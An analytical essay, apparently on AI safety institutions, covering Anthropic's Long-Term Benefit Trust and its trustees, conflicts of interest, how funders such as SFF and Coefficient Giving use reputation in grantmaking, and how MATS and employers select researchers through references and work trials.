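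### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gives its members formal power over a frontier AI company, while most ties of this kind give a person some information and perhaps some influence. Anthropic announced in September 2023 that five trustees would hold a special class of stock, with the right to elect and remove a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. The trustees would serve one-year terms and have no financial stake in the company.

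Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search:

- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute
- Kanika Bahl, head of Evidence Action, a global health charity
- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Paul Christiano, founder of ARC
- Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures US, an umbrella organisation for EA projects

According to the public grant lists of Open Philanthropy and GiveWell, at least one of the two had funded each trustee's organisation. Shah had also been GiveWell's managing director. Anthropic had filled its independent body from a fairly small professional circle, but these ties do not show that all five trustees were effective altruists. RAND, for instance, is far older and larger than the movement.

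Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left the following April for his government job. That left Shah, Bahl and Robinson, so for a while the trustees came even more narrowly from EA and the global health charities close to it.

The next trustees came from elsewhere. In 2025 the Trust added Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a defence and foreign policy think tank. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge and then president of the Carnegie Endowment, had joined. Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms, and Robinson was by then CEO of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Ben Bernanke, a Nobel laureate in economics and former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July. After the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs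 was appointed in October, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) listed the members as Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs, with one seat vacant.

The Trust's links to EA have loosened. Shah is the only founding trustee left, and the Trust no longer includes anyone who runs an EA organisation. It has also chosen directors from outside the movement, such as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Some of the old connections remain, however, since Open Philanthropy has funded Fontaine's think tank.

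In August 2026, seven months after joining the Trust, Cuéllar resigned from it to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He had led Carnegie when Karnofsky worked there, and Karnofsky had praised him for taking AI risk seriously. None of this shows that Cuéllar was a lenient trustee or that Karnofsky helped get him appointed. But a trustee with no shares can still have a reason to please the company if it might offer them a job.

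Stubbs had a smaller connection of this sort. While advising Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences on generative AI, he helped its members get access to Claude and other models. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reported that the faculty had announced his departure from the advisory role less than three weeks earlier, and that he would stay on its AI committee.

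The trustees choose their own successors but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped Anthropic design the Trust. A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent, which the lawyers describe as a safeguard for stockholders.

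Vacancies can also weaken the Trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists who elected each director as of 7 October 2026. The Trust was entitled to four of the seven seats but had filled only three, so its appointees made up half of the six sitting directors. In a tie, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally cast the deciding vote. The trustees could have fixed this themselves, since they are responsible for filling the vacant seat.

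Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, confirms that the Trust elects a majority of the board and that a company organised by Anthropic's co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Some influence also runs from the company to nonprofits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares held by two charities.

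### What interlocks do

Researchers studied interlocks between ordinary companies long before AI safety existed. The sociologist Mark Mizruchi reviewed their work in *What Do Interlocks Do?* (1996). Some of the best evidence concerns how information spreads through interlocks. In 1991 Gerald Davis found that companies were more likely to adopt a "poison pill", a defence against hostile takeovers, if they shared directors with companies that already had one. In 1993 Pamela Haunschild found that managers tended to imitate the acquisitions of companies on whose boards they sat.

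Similar companies may choose similar directors, so these studies don't prove that the directors spread the ideas. But that explanation is plausible, and it fits AI safety well. Karnofsky could bring what he had learned about responsible scaling to Anthropic by working there, even without authority over the company.

A respected director also makes an organisation look more trustworthy to investors, officials and possible recruits who can't inspect it closely. Bernanke's presence on the Trust probably does this for Anthropic, whatever he contributes to its decisions. A little-known nonprofit can gain standing in turn if its head is a trustee of a famous company.

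There is weaker evidence that organisations use interlocks (directors shared between boards) to control each other. In 1983 Donald Palmer looked at interlocks that had ended by accident, such as when a director died or retired, and found that companies mostly didn't restore them. If banks had placed directors on company boards to direct the companies, as some sociologists used to think, they should have sent replacements. Many interlocks seem to arise because a particular person is well connected, without either organisation needing the link.

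Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in the year that Karnofsky left it. Her appointment could be read as the funder keeping its seat, although she had by then moved to a university research centre and had relevant expertise. One replacement is too little evidence to tell whether this was a deliberate policy or the result of a small pool of candidates.

Johan Chu and Gerald Davis found in 2016 that large American companies had become much less connected through shared directors since about 2000, as boards stopped favouring people who already held several other seats. The same could happen in AI safety if organisations looked for directors outside their existing circles, as the Trust has begun to do.

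### Conflict-of-interest rules

In many cases, US law bars a person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies, but this doesn't cover a funder and the group it supports. Charities mostly write their own rules, and the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, publishes a sample policy. Under that policy, a board member with a financial interest in a decision, including one held through family, must disclose it. The member may give a presentation but then leaves the room while the others discuss and vote. The others look for a comparable deal that would avoid the conflict, and the minutes record what happened.

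AI safety organisations have handled conflicts of interest in several other ways. Open Philanthropy published the personal ties behind its OpenAI grant. Anthropic pays trustees only for their time and service, and doesn't let them hold its equity. Matheny gave up his seat before a conflict arose, and Karnofsky gave up a job. Resignation is the most convincing of these methods because it doesn't depend on anyone's self-control, but the field is too small for everyone with a conflict to resign.

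Recusal works reasonably well when a conflict of interest affects one identifiable vote. It does much less about earlier steps, such as choosing which projects to consider. Suppose a funder's staff consider 10% of projects run by strangers and 40% of those run by their friends. Without recusal, they approve three-quarters of the friends' projects they consider, so a friend has a 30% chance of funding. If everyone with a conflict steps aside, the approval rate for friends' projects falls to half, the same as for strangers', but a friend still has a 20% chance of funding, compared with 5% for a stranger.

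In this example, friends are still four times as likely to get money even though recusal removes all the bias from the final decision. Part of that gap may be fair, because good grantmakers tend to know good researchers. But the recusal records would look perfect whether or not the gap was fair. This matters in practice at Coefficient Giving, because its staff find most of its grants themselves.

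Recusal also doesn't undo what colleagues have already heard. If a grantmaker hands a friend's proposal to a colleague, that colleague may have heard the friend praised for months. Rules about votes also don't cover a grantmaker who goes easy on an AI company because they might want to work there one day. No public evidence suggests that Karnofsky or Carlsmith did this, but there would probably be none even if someone had.

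A funder could address some of these problems by recording who first suggested each project and asking an outsider to review a sample of projects it never considered. A company could agree not to hire its overseers for a year after they step down, which would have delayed Cuéllar's move. These rules have drawbacks. Evan Hubinger could recognise the promise of Timaeus early because he had mentored its founder, and a strict policy would have kept him out of the decision to fund it.

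## How grantmakers use reputation to decide who gets money

Evan Hubinger had mentored the founder of Timaeus before helping to fund it. Most grantmakers know much less about their applicants. They have a proposal, perhaps a call with the applicant, and whatever they can learn from people they trust. Those people's opinions can affect who hears about a grant, who gets one and who later gets another.

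### From first contact to renewal

Coefficient Giving's AI teams fund proposals that people send them, renew earlier grants, and recruit founders for new organisations. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) calls judging submitted proposals "passive grantmaking" and creating new projects "active grantmaking". He did both at Coefficient for two and a half years.

In active grantmaking, reputation matters from the first step because staff choose whom to approach. In 2025 Open Philanthropy told would-be applicants that it expected to fund very few unsolicited proposals. Now called Coefficient Giving, it still takes applications all year round for training programmes and similar work (*Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*). But it closed its open call on AI governance in January 2026 so that staff could spend more time looking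 for gaps themselves, according to a copy of its notice on the grants website Granted AI. Governance researchers with no contacts now have one fewer way to get a grantmaker's attention.

Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, describes active grantmaking as thinking of a good project and then searching one's own network for somebody to run it. Muehlhauser's account in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* is more encouraging for outsiders. He says much of Coefficient's success with new organisations came from finding founders outside its staff's immediate networks. Both could be right, since a grantmaker can reach strangers by asking contacts for names.

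Once there is a proposal, a grantmaker investigates it and writes a recommendation for senior colleagues. Kim, who is developing a course for new grantmakers, splits the investigation into two questions, whether the project is worth doing and whether the applicant is the right person to do it. References help with the second question. One reader objected that referees have little reason to be honest, and that people who knew an applicant as a software engineer can't tell whether the applicant would make a good founder. Complaints can also reach funders through the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism.

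The grantmaker's own reputation matters too. Hazell says a grant can look obvious to someone who has spent months on a subject but not to the chief executive who must approve it, so the grantmaker has to argue for it. Grantmakers also exchange information with their counterparts at other funders. Hazell guesses that the equivalent of only 30 to 60 people working full-time investigate AI safety grants worldwide, so an applicant who impresses or annoys one grantmaker may soon be known to several.

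Grantmakers have little time to assess proposals, so a familiar name helps an applicant more. Hazell regularly saw plausible proposals fail or sit in a queue because nobody could look at them properly. Kim says evaluations at Coefficient regularly take months, far longer than the one for Jacob Tsimerman's institute.

Existing grantees have a further advantage, because the funder has watched them work and often has private information about the results. One Coefficient grantmaker said in the discussion of Muehlhauser's post that some renewals go through very quickly, while others involve long conversations about strategy. Muehlhauser explained that a good organisation may still not get more money, because it may be waiting in the queue, may have received a grant too recently to be reviewed again, or may want money for something useful that falls below Coefficient's bar.

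### Why a fair-minded grantmaker favours acquaintances

Suppose a grantmaker who wants only to fund the best work reads two applications and rates both 80 out of 100. She worked with one applicant last year and has never heard of the other. She knows that proposals can mislead, so she moves each rating towards 50, the quality she would expect from a typical applicant:

Estimated quality = prior + r·(signal − prior)

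The prior is 50 and the signal is 80. The remaining term, r, is the signal's reliability, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (perfect). The grantmaker has seen the acquaintance's work, so r is 0.8 and the estimate is 50 + 0.8 × (80 − 50) = 74. For the stranger, r is only 0.3 and the estimate is 59. If the bar is 70, she funds the acquaintance and rejects the stranger.

Both estimates are the best she can make with these reliabilities, and she hasn't favoured anyone. But the stranger would need a signal of about 117 out of 100 to reach the bar, which is impossible.

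The same thing happens across a whole pool of applicants. Suppose quality among both acquaintances and strangers follows a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. About 16% of each group has a true quality above 70, but the grantmaker's estimate is above 70 for about 13% of the acquaintances and only 3% of the strangers.

Being known helps only people who make a good impression. If an acquaintance and a stranger both had signals of 40 and the bar were 45, the grantmaker would estimate the acquaintance at 42 and the stranger at 47, and would fund the stranger. AI safety funders reject most of what they see, so the bar is well above the average applicant, which puts unknown applicants at a disadvantage.

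The example also assumes the grantmaker knows how reliable her information is. If most of the praise she has heard repeats one person's opinion, the true r might be 0.5. The right estimate would then be 65, and she would be wrong to fund the acquaintance. Friendship probably makes this mistake more likely, because people tend to feel they know their friends' abilities well.

A stranger with a signal of 80 needs an r of about 0.67 to reach the bar. A small trial grant or a careful interview might achieve that, but would take more of the grantmaker's time. Kim suggests that funders publish worked-out projects and then look for somebody to carry them out. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, already does something similar by paying $10,000 for a project proposal that it publishes, even if the author doesn't want to run the project. This approach would help people with good ideas and no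 reputation, but the funder would still need to find out who could do the work.

Another approach is to make endorsements easier to find. Brooks (2026), in *We're building grantmaking.ai*, announced a public database of projects that need funding, with a "trust and signal layer" on top. This could help small funders learn more about people they have never met, but if they all relied on the same few endorsements, they could all make the same mistake.

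### Who decides, and how

The main funders with a public procedure differ in how many people must like an application.

| Funder | Main way in | Who judges | How they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Staff search, some open calls | One investigator | A senior colleague usually approves |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Open form | An investigator and other fund managers | Average score |
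| Manifund | Public proposal or direct approach | Individual regrantors | Each spends their own budget |
| SFF | Long form, then a first approval | 12 recommenders in 2025 | S-process |
| Lightcone Commons | Form with four questions | Evaluators in their own areas | S-process |

The Long-Term Future Fund, since succeeded by the Transformative AI Fund, was unusually open to people without contacts. Its former chair reports in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that it funded 34 of 211 applications (16%) in 2020 and 263 of 878 (30%) in the year to March 2023, when the average grant was about $35,000. A fund manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved a grant if the average score passed a threshold, which it had raised to 2.9 by the time it described the system.

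Averaging limits the effect of one person's enthusiasm. If the investigator gives an applicant 5 and two colleagues who know less about the subject give 1, the average is 2.33 and the application fails. A Manifund regrantor with the same opinion as the investigator could simply make the grant. This helps when the regrantor knows something the others don't, as Hubinger did, but it also allows grants based only on fondness for the applicant.

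### The S-process

The S-process, short for "simulation process", is an algorithm for combining the opinions of several advisers without averaging them. SFF developed it, and Lightcone Commons now uses it too. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) outlines how it works. Each adviser draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good another dollar would do as the applicant's total funding grows. The advisers then take turns giving money to whichever applicant has the highest remaining value on their own curve.

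In this simplified example, two advisers give $100,000 at a time. The numbers are the values they put on an applicant's first, second and third $100,000.

| Applicant | Ana's values | Ben's values |
|---|---|---|
| Research group | 10, 6, 2 | 8, 5, 2 |
| Policy group | 7, 4, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Training course | 3, 2, 1 | 9, 7, 3 |

Suppose each adviser has $200,000 to direct. Ana first gives $100,000 to the research group, which she values at 10. Another $100,000 for the group is worth 5 to Ben, so he funds the training course, which he values at 9. Ana then prefers the policy group, at 7, to more research, at 6. Ben gives the training course a second $100,000. The research group and the policy group end up with $100,000 each, and the training course with $200,000.

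If the software had averaged the two sets of values first, the research group and the training course would have received $200,000 each and the policy group nothing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) confirms that the system generally favours applicants who excite at least one recommender over those everyone moderately likes. For example, SFF recommended $1.6 million for MIRI in 2025, nearly all of it from the three recommenders in one of its specialised tracks, while a simulated recommender that averaged everybody's curves gave MIRI nothing.

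The funder also has curves, which show how much they value deferring to each adviser. In the example, a funder who trusted Ana more might let her direct $300,000 and Ben direct $100,000. Ana would then have a third turn, and $100,000 would move from the training course to the research group. An applicant's grant therefore depends on the advisers' opinions of the applicant and the funder's opinion of the advisers.

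These opinions can affect where a lot of money goes. SFF had expected its "Freedom" and "Fairness" tracks, each with three recommenders, to direct $2 million to $4 million apiece in 2025. The Freedom recommenders directed $14 million and the Fairness recommenders $1.8 million. The difference probably reflects Tallinn's confidence in particular people as well as the quality of the applications, although SFF doesn't publish his curves.

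### What the advisers know

The algorithm treats each curve as given, so personal knowledge matters when the advisers draw them. SFF asked its 2026 recommenders for about 30 hours of work on roughly 200 applications, or about nine minutes each. Mowshowitz, who has taken part four times, spent well over 30 hours and still felt short of time, even though he had evaluated many of the applicants before. Applicants he already knew started with an advantage, even if nobody intended it.

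A first-time recommender from the same round gives a harsher account in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026). This recommender read no application in full, said recommenders often relied on AI summaries, and complained of lacking information that professional grantmakers have. Nobody at SFF is responsible for following applicants from year to year. One colleague drew curves implying that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, then changed them after the recommender objected. Another recommender replied that the figure may have been theirs and made more sense in context.

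The head of the company that runs SFF answered that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 applications and could divide up the rest. That would allow 36 minutes for each of the 50. He also said a shorter form would attract more careless applications. Mowshowitz thought the specific criticisms were valid but still viewed the process positively, and the critic thought SFF did substantially more good than harm.

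Advisers who lack their own knowledge rely on other people's. One SFF recommender explained a decision about the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington, by writing, "I was mainly deferring to what DC people told me." The algorithm used the recommender's number just as it would have after a long investigation.

Some applicants never reach the recommenders. To be sure of an evaluation in 2025, an applicant first had to persuade one of SFF's speculators to approve a quick grant. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-process and now runs Lightcone Commons, said in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that SFF also permanently bans anyone who appears to advocate violence, even in a joke by a fictional character, and that this has a chilling effect. This is one side's account, from someone who runs a competing platform.

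Lightcone Commons tries to save time by letting evaluators ignore applications outside their areas, as Mowshowitz plans to do. This should make their judgements better informed, but an unusual project might fall outside everybody's area. Evaluators also earn money directly from a reputation for good judgement, because they receive 2% of the money that goes through them. An evaluator whom funders trust with $5 million would make $100,000.

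### The census of grantmaking staff

In June 2025 CAIP's former head published a census of the AI safety grantmaking staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF. He searched their LinkedIn profiles and official biographies for experience at philanthropic organisations outside EA. He found six people with such experience, none of whom appeared to have made grants outside EA. One had been a chief fundraiser, three had worked for mainstream nonprofits for a few years, and two had briefly held roles that seemed unrelated to grants.

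He had a stake in the argument, because all five funders had turned CAIP down, it had run out of money to pay its staff, and he was arguing that funders should support more political advocacy of the kind it did. He sent the funders a draft a week before publication. By his account, several corrected details, but none of the corrections changed his main point. His count also left out people who make grants in other fields. One person at Longview, for example, had spent ten years running nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation, a large American foundation.

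The census is reasonably good evidence that the staff came from a narrow professional background, but not that they chose badly, since nobody compared their grants with those made by people trained elsewhere. A former government grants officer might run a fairer competition but still struggle to judge a research plan about deceptive AI models.

His other complaint was that the funders didn't use written rubrics, which give a set number of points for each criterion. He had spent five years running competitions for homelessness funding, in which a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised. Applicants knew the criteria in advance, independent judges scored the applicants, and everyone could see the results. He thought grantmakers without rubrics would drift towards whatever they found appealing, which for former researchers would be research.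 He wanted grantmakers to be able to overrule the scores as long as they explained why.

Open Philanthropy published criteria, including an applicant's track record and strategic judgement, but said it weighed them "holistically". When it rejected CAIP, it praised the group's policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes". A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said the fund had no universal criteria because it deliberately included people with different principles. Another manager once suggested estimating how much each project reduced the risk of catastrophe, but came to think such calculations were too difficult to do correctly. A grantmaker also warned that groups would chase points under a scoring system, for example by holding hundreds of useless meetings with congressional staff.

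A funder can score the quality of meetings as well as their number, which weakens the objection about chasing points. The difficulty of measuring results is more serious, because nobody can count the catastrophes prevented by a policy paper the way an inspector counts apartments. A rubric for AI safety would probably give many of its points for track record and expertise, which grantmakers would still judge partly by reputation. But it would at least show applicants how much those things counted.

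Being known to a grantmaker can also hurt an applicant, as may have happened to CAIP. One of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers had worked at CAIP until February 2024. According to CAIP's former head, this person thought political advocacy was unpromising and the group wasn't getting the right kind of results. The fund rejected CAIP the following month in a standard letter that gave no reasons, so it isn't clear whether the manager's opinion played any part.

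### What a rejection means

Muehlhauser had tried to correct some of these inferences in November 2024. In *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024), he wrote that people could not tell from a rejection why Open Philanthropy had turned a project down, and that most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. Often the staff thought a project was good but believed another funder would suit it better, or had other priorities that quarter. They sometimes recommended such projects to other donors, who declined most of them. He added that a grant did not mean Open Philanthropy agreed with everything the grantee did.

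A single rejection should still lower an observer's opinion of an applicant slightly, but a grant can raise it much more. Suppose 30% of applicants are strong, and a funder accepts 40% of the strong ones and 5% of the weak ones. The chance that an applicant is strong falls from 30% to 21% after a rejection and rises to 77% after a grant.

Several rejections are harder to interpret than one. If five funders with these acceptance rates judged an applicant independently and all said no, the chance that the applicant was strong would fall to about 4%. If four of them had copied the first funder's decision, it would still be 21%. Outsiders who know only that five funders said no can't tell whether the decisions were independent, because grantmakers usually share their opinions of applicants in private.

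## How employers use reputation to decide who gets hired

Employers in AI safety have as much trouble judging strangers as grantmakers do, and a bad hire wastes scarce supervision as well as money. In late 2025, the mentoring programme MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. The interviewees described plenty of talented juniors but too few senior people to supervise them, so organisations mostly wanted candidates who could already work alone. The evidence they trusted most was their own experience of working with the candidate, or that of a trusted colleague.

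### The usual route

Someone who wants to do AI safety research typically takes a course, gets into a fellowship, gets a reference from a mentor there, does a work trial for an employer and then receives an offer. Many people skip a step, but each step gives an employer a different kind of information.

A course shows that a person is interested and knows the basic ideas, which is sometimes enough for employers. Several of the 38 leaders surveyed by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours said that a course or fellowship from BlueDot Impact could give someone enough background for jobs outside technical research, if the person was talented or had one to three years of relevant experience (Barnes, 2025, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*).

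A fellowship pays someone to spend a few months on a project under an established researcher. Employers learn that the fellow got through a hard selection, and they can look at the fellow's work. But a fellowship no longer makes a candidate unusual. By an estimate from spring 2026, 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete research fellowships that year, about twice McAleese's narrow count of everyone working in the field in September 2025.

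The mentor's reference helps employers tell those fellows apart. The people MATS interviewed gave little weight to ordinary academic letters, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". They gave much more weight to a "calibrated" reference, one from an AI safety researcher whose standards they know. If a mentor who has supervised 30 fellows calls someone the second best of them, an employer can tell roughly how good that person is.

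In a work trial, the candidate does a sample of the job, so the employer needn't rely on anyone else's opinion. Some interviewees wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people as a three-month fellowship. Others thought three months was already too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. In a short trial, employers would probably identify most of the people who can't do the work but struggle to identify those who could lead it.

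An offer then adds to the person's reputation, since the next employer will see that this one chose them.

Both sources are imprecise about how hiring works. Barnes summarised the leaders' answers without saying how many gave each one, and their advice to job hunters to publish work and attend events doesn't show whom they had hired. MATS reported its impressions from interviews with organisations it chose, and it supplies the kind of reference its interviewees said they wanted. But it also reported an exception that doesn't flatter its programme: frontier AI companies mostly use engineers they already employ for the jobs that put safety methods into products.

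### What MATS does for its fellows

MATS is the clearest example of a fellowship that works as a hiring route. Its summer 2026 cohort, the largest until then, had 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The mentors came from organisations including Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center and the UK's AI Security Institute. In the largest group, researchers from several of these employers pitched projects in the first week, and fellows chose a project and worked with the person who had pitched it. MATS says people from this group often go on to long-term jobs at Anthropic, Redwood or OpenAI. By then the employer has watched them work for months, at little cost because philanthropic funders such as Coefficient Giving help pay for the programme.

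As of November 2026, MATS reported that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 were working in AI alignment, transparency and security, compared with an earlier figure of 80% for alumni from before 2025. The newer figure includes people who had less time to find a job, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the programme has become less useful. Neither figure shows how many alumni would have entered the field without the programme.

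MATS also surveyed alumni in 2025 about how the programme had helped them, and 123 responded. Of those who named a benefit, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. In its commentary, MATS concludes that alumni credit connections and credentials more than skill. Skill was the most common single answer, but the three answers about reputation add up to 75 mentions, some of which may come from the same people. Alumni chose whether to respond, and those with good jobs were probably more willing to.

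An older survey found similar results. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) responded. When asked what had helped them in job applications, 49% mentioned skills and 38% mentioned credentials that employers could recognise. 63% had also met a research collaborator through the programme. These benefits would be hard to separate even with better data, because a fellow who learns more also gives the mentor more to praise.

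### What MATS's own selection shows

Admission to MATS resembles a hiring decision, and MATS has published unusually detailed data about it. Each mentor's "stream", a group working on one research agenda, used to review its own applicants. MATS centralised part of the review in the cohort before summer 2026, and in summer 2026 it reviewed all applications centrally before mentors saw them.

MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows the 2,203 people who applied for that summer. A language model screened out the clearly unsuitable ones and scored the rest, and 804 applicants reached the mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them as people they would like to work with, and MATS made offers to 126, or 5.7% of all applicants.

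For experimental research, the largest track, the central score was:

Score = 0.50·R + 0.35·T + 0.15·S

R stands for research skills, T for technical skills and S for soft skills, such as communication. MATS multiplied R by 1 if an applicant's experience matched the streams directly, by 0.85 if it came from a neighbouring area and by 0.6 if it came from a distant one. An applicant with equal marks for all three would lose a fifth of the total for having a distant background. The formula doesn't include references or reward knowing a mentor, but it rewards having already done similar work, which is easier for people with contacts in the field.

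Mentors could read references when they made their choices. In MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, an AI system sorted each applicant's referees by where they worked. These are some of the results:

| Where a referee worked | Applicants with such a referee | Share ranked by a mentor | Share ranked among all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% | 7.2% |
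| University, in AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% | 7.1% |
| Government or policy organisation | 147 | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| AI industry | 324 | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% | 9.2% |

Applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation were 2.7 times as likely to impress a mentor. Mentors may have been responding to experience rather than to the referee, since people usually get such a referee by working in AI safety. Such a referee wasn't necessary for success, as 140 of the 189 applicants whom mentors ranked didn't have one.

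The referee's employer was an even weaker guide among applicants for experimental research who had reached the mentors. Suppose an observer has to tell an applicant whom a mentor ranked from one whom no mentor ranked, knowing only whether each had an AI safety referee. If the observer tossed a coin whenever both or neither had one, they would be right about 57% of the time.

### Did the referees lead mentors astray?

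If mentors had admitted weaker people because they knew the referees, those fellows should have done worse. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports mentors' ratings out of 10 for 86 fellows from the previous cohort. The 32 with an AI safety referee averaged 7.65 and the other 54 averaged 7.31. This is weak evidence against favouritism, because the difference is small and mentors may also give higher ratings to people whose referees they know.

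The pattern is reversed for university referees in AI and machine learning. Applicants with such a referee were more likely to get a mentor's approval in summer 2026, but in the earlier cohort, fellows with one averaged 7.18, compared with 7.67 for those without. Selectors may have given academic letters slightly too much weight, as the employers MATS interviewed might have guessed, or the difference could be chance.

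Knowing that a fellow had an AI safety referee did not improve predictions once MATS accounted for its central reviewers' scores. The reviewers had apparently learned the same thing from the rest of the application. But MATS looked only at where referees worked, not what they wrote, which is what makes a "calibrated" reference useful.

MATS (2026), which summarises 31 of these analyses, found that applications predicted fellows' later performance poorly. They explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts. This supports the employers who want to see a candidate at work. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in, but across three cohorts they had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings.

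Centralising part of MATS's review made no visible difference to the quality of fellows. Mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 in the four cohorts up to that change. MATS had no ratings yet for summer 2026, so it couldn't tell whether fully centralised review had selected better fellows.

### Prior contact, location and shared views

The closest thing to a measured effect of prior contact comes from the trainees of Neel Nanda, a mentor who studies the inner workings of neural networks and runs his own selection. According to MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, 23 of his trainees applied for summer 2026. The central score would have excluded 14 of them, but mentors still ranked eight of those 14, mostly through Nanda's own process. Mentors ranked none of the 892 other applicants in the same track who failed at that stage, but few of those applicants had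 a chance to impress a mentor, which weakens the comparison.

Nanda's trainees had an advantage that the score didn't capture, but that advantage may have been that he had seen their work. According to *Neel Nanda MATS Applications*, he selected an earlier cohort through an open call and a research task of 12 to 20 hours, then a five-week paid trial in which about 32 people competed for about eight places. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*, Nanda said that five of his eight fellows in a previous cohort had had minimal experience in his subfield. People he didn't know could therefore become known to him through their work.

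MATS doesn't list location among the main findings of its selection analysis. Most fellows work from Berkeley once accepted, and the programme pays for housing and travel, which helps people who couldn't otherwise afford to move there. The selection data therefore can't show whether living near other researchers helps someone get a job afterwards.

Applicants to MATS who agreed more with the field's views were more likely to be ranked by mentors. MATS asked applicants to put AI risks in order and scored how closely their answers matched a reference order. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that mentors ranked 15.1% of the fifth of applicants who matched it best and 3.8% of the fifth who matched it worst. A close match may show an understanding of the subject, but the question could also penalise someone who understands it well and disagrees. The number of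 kinds of AI safety activity an applicant had taken part in made almost no difference, so taking many courses doesn't seem to be a good way to get in.

Persistence may help more. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of newcomers. Returning applicants may have improved, or the least promising may have given up. Mentors still ranked 102 first-time applicants.

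### Why employers like referrals

*Social Networks and Labor-Market Outcomes* (Montgomery, 1991) shows how referrals can get well-connected people better jobs even when employers have no wish to favour them. In the model, employers can't see a worker's ability before hiring, but workers tend to know others of similar ability. An employer with a good worker therefore has reason to hire that worker's friends.

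Suppose 100 of 200 candidates are strong. Fifty of the 200 have a friend among an employer's best staff, and 40 of those 50 are strong. Employers hire all 50. Only 60 of the remaining 150 are strong, so the share of strong candidates in the pool falls from 50% to 40%, even though no one's ability has changed. In Montgomery's model, employers respond by offering lower wages to candidates without such a friend. An AI safety organisation might instead spend less time on their applications.

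A work test can remove much of the disadvantage strangers face. If 80% of strong candidates and 20% of weak ones pass it, about 73% of the strangers who pass are strong, which is close to the 80% among candidates with a friend on the staff before any test. The friend still helps, since a candidate who has one and also passes the test has a 94% chance of being strong.

Referred workers might do better because the person referring them knows something about their ability, because they work harder to avoid embarrassing a friend, or because their manager likes them more and judges their work generously. Pallais and Sands (2016), in *Why the Referential Treatment?*, distinguished between some of these explanations with three field experiments in an online labour market. They hired both referred and unreferred workers themselves and measured what the workers did, so favouritism by managers couldn't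 explain the results. J-PAL's *The Effect of Referrals in an Online Labor Market* gives the sample as 1,266 people, including those who made the referrals.

Pallais and Sands found that referred workers performed better and were more likely to stay than their résumés alone would have predicted. Their referrers evidently knew something about them that an employer couldn't see. Referred workers did especially well when they worked with their referrer, but there was no evidence that they tried harder for the sake of that relationship or to protect the referrer's position.

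This last result counts against one common explanation. *Employee Referrals and Efficiency Wages* (2002) sets out a model in which hard-working staff put pressure on the people they refer, so the employer spends less on supervision. Such pressure could still matter in AI safety, where a referrer and a new colleague may share an office and friends, unlike most people who meet through an online job site.

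The experiments only partly support using referrals in AI safety. An online task is short and easy to check, while the value of a research project may take years to become clear. A colleague who praises someone's "research taste", the ability to pick promising problems, may only be repeating other people's opinions. Friends may also work well together partly because they share assumptions, and shared assumptions are less useful if the job is to find flaws in a safety test.

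Evidence from universities supports employers' preference for referees whose standards they know. *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022) studied admissions to economics PhDs from 2013 to 2019. Referees who wrote several letters had more influence than those who wrote one, and their letters were more informative. So admissions staff had good reason to trust them, but an equally able student who didn't know such a referee was at a disadvantage.

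### Experienced people from other fields

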